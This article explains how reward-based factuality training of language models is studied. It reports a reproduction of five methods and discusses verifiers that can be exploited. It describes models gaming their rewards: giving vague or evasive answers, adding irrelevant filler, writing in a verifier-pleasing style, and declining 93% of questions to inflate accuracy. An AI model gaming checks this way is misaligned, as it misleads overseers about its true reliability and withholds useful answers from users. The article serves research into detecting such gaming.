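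Taken alone, this reward never favours adding detail. If an answer has n claims, each false with probability e, and the verifier catches each false one with probability d, the expected reward is (1 − e·d)ⁿ. Every additional claim multiplies this by 1 − e·d, which cannot be more than 1, and an empty answer would get full marks. Training therefore has to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

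where the second term is the usual penalty for changing the model too much. With β at 0.001 in one test, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any general test fell by more than 10%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that models can avoid hallucinations by giving less information.

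The rule is more lenient than it sounds because it checks only for contradictions. Training compares several answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing if they all score zero. About three quarters of the claims in the original model's biographies were unsupported, so nearly every biography would fail if each claim needed support, whereas some pass under the more lenient rule. But an invented detail about an obscure person also passes if none of the retrieved pages mentions it.

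Partial credit worked less well. When the same verifier rated accuracy from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in a style that the verifier favoured. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the model wrote true statements that were less relevant.

### Five methods on a common test

Researchers usually test such methods with their own models, questions and scores, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five of them. The five are FLAME; Meta's method, which they call FactGRPO; FactAlign, which trains models on labels for whole answers and single sentences; KnowRL, which rewards correct facts in a model's reasoning; and FAITH, which gives the model an estimate of its knowledge of the subject. The study does not include Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward.

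The researchers first tried to repeat each method in its original setting:

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted short questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
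| FactGRPO | Change in biography precision | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| FAITH | Average change in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

None of the methods' published results reproduced in full. FLAME still made biographies more accurate than standard training did, by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6, but its answers were clearly less popular. The FactAlign model that its developers released improved on its starting point by 2.7 points, but the version that Amatya and colleagues trained without some of the original data got worse.

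KnowRL's figures match well, but they mean little because its accuracy measure excludes questions that the model declines to answer. After training, the model declined 93% of questions, up from 10%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two out of 500.

To compare the five methods, Amatya and colleagues applied each to the Llama model that Meta had used. They used VeriScore to check 490 biographies and about 250 answers to other factual requests, and added two sets of short questions, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The second column below gives F1@20 after removing claims that didn't address the request.

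| Model | Biography precision | Biography F1@20, relevant claims | Precision on other requests | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 0.291 | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 0.342 | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.036 | 10.1% | 17.0% |

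Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, both on biographies after the relevance filter. One was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20, which depends on the choice of K. The other was FAITH's gain in precision, but FAITH replies in a single short sentence.

FactGRPO also guessed much more often on short questions. In a set of 1,000, the untrained model attempted 188 and got 154 wrong, while FactGRPO attempted 586 and got 534 wrong. The claim-based reward probably didn't cause this, because the model behaved almost the same way after the earlier training step, in which it only imitates sample answers. For every method, the reward-based or preference-based step changed long-form precision and F1@K by less than three points, and none of these changes was significant.

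The FactGRPO reward would still give credit for irrelevant facts. The answer that described garden designers instead of Diego Suarez scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. The model that wrote it was trained without the quality term, but the later version, trained with it, behaved much the same because the term added only about 0.03 to an average reward of 0.3. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such filler. However, the share was at least as high for the other methods that gave long answers, so the reward doesn't seem to have made filler more common in this test.

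These results are only weak evidence against the original methods. Amatya and colleagues gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They ran the training once for each method and had to replace several components that the developers hadn't released. A full-scale run might recover more of the gains. The study does show that none of the five methods easily produces improvements in a new setting with modest resources. Training the models took about 770 processor-hours, 547 of them for FLAME.

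The scores are also uncertain. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical claims from fewer than half of them. Replacing the judge for the short questions changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, though the large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH remained. To audit VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the program's labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their shared verdict on 84%. They also judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims.

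VeriScore's wrong rejections also make the models look less accurate than they are. The untrained model's biographies averaged 12.0 accepted and 15.6 rejected claims, so 43% passed. If 97% of the acceptances and 65% of the rejections were correct, as in the audit, the true figure would be about 62%. This correction is rough, because the audit sample contained a fixed mix of claims and the rates leave out claims the two researchers disagreed on. But the 19-point gap is far larger than most of the differences between the methods. The ranking could still be right if VeriScore makes the same mistakes for every model, but training on its verdicts could make those mistakes differ between models.

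### Learning the verifier's mistakes

A verifier that is accurate on ordinary answers may become less accurate on answers from a model trained against it. Suppose it misses one false claim in ten. If the misses are random, the model has no pattern to exploit, and true claims still score higher on average. But if the verifier always accepts a wrong year when the rest of the sentence is correct, training does not penalize those errors.

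Experiments on tasks with programmatic checks support this distinction. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two corrections to a verifier removed equally many errors, yet the models trained with them differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a small model with overly lenient verifiers while an exact verifier measured its true score. In every run with one of these lenient verifiers, the model finished with a lower true score than one trained with the exact verifier. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier is safe to train on. However, these tasks have exact answers, unlike writing a biography.

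Mahmoud and colleagues observed the problem in long answers. They trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with a stronger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B. At intervals during training, they took the rubric items for which each model had just started to earn credit and measured the share that three leading models all rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

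On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak verifier's scores did not reflect this decline, because they kept rising until the end of training.

In a third of the wrongly credited cases, the rubric item had two parts and the answer contained only one. For example, an item might require a drug's dose and frequency, and the verifier would accept an answer with just the dose. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but lacked the required content. Both verifiers made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. A better verifier may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

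A team can look for such problems by testing the finished model with a different verifier. The Meta researchers did this in part. They trained with their own fast version of VeriScore and measured the results with the original, which uses different language models. But both versions follow the same procedure, so they could miss the same errors, and the researchers acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks.

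Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second verifier. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose during useful training. With the weak verifier, it levelled off or fell at about the point where the stronger judges' scores stopped improving.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) takes its training reward from signals inside the model instead of from an external verifier. It reports that the trained model produced 10% fewer hallucinations and made somewhat fewer claims. Training could in principle distort those signals too, so this approach still needs an independent check.

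People can check the verifier directly by looking up random samples of the claims it accepts before and after training. If 3% of the accepted claims are false before training and 10% are false after, samples of 200 would contain about six and 20 false claims, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Measured precision could rise over the same period because those false claims count as supported.
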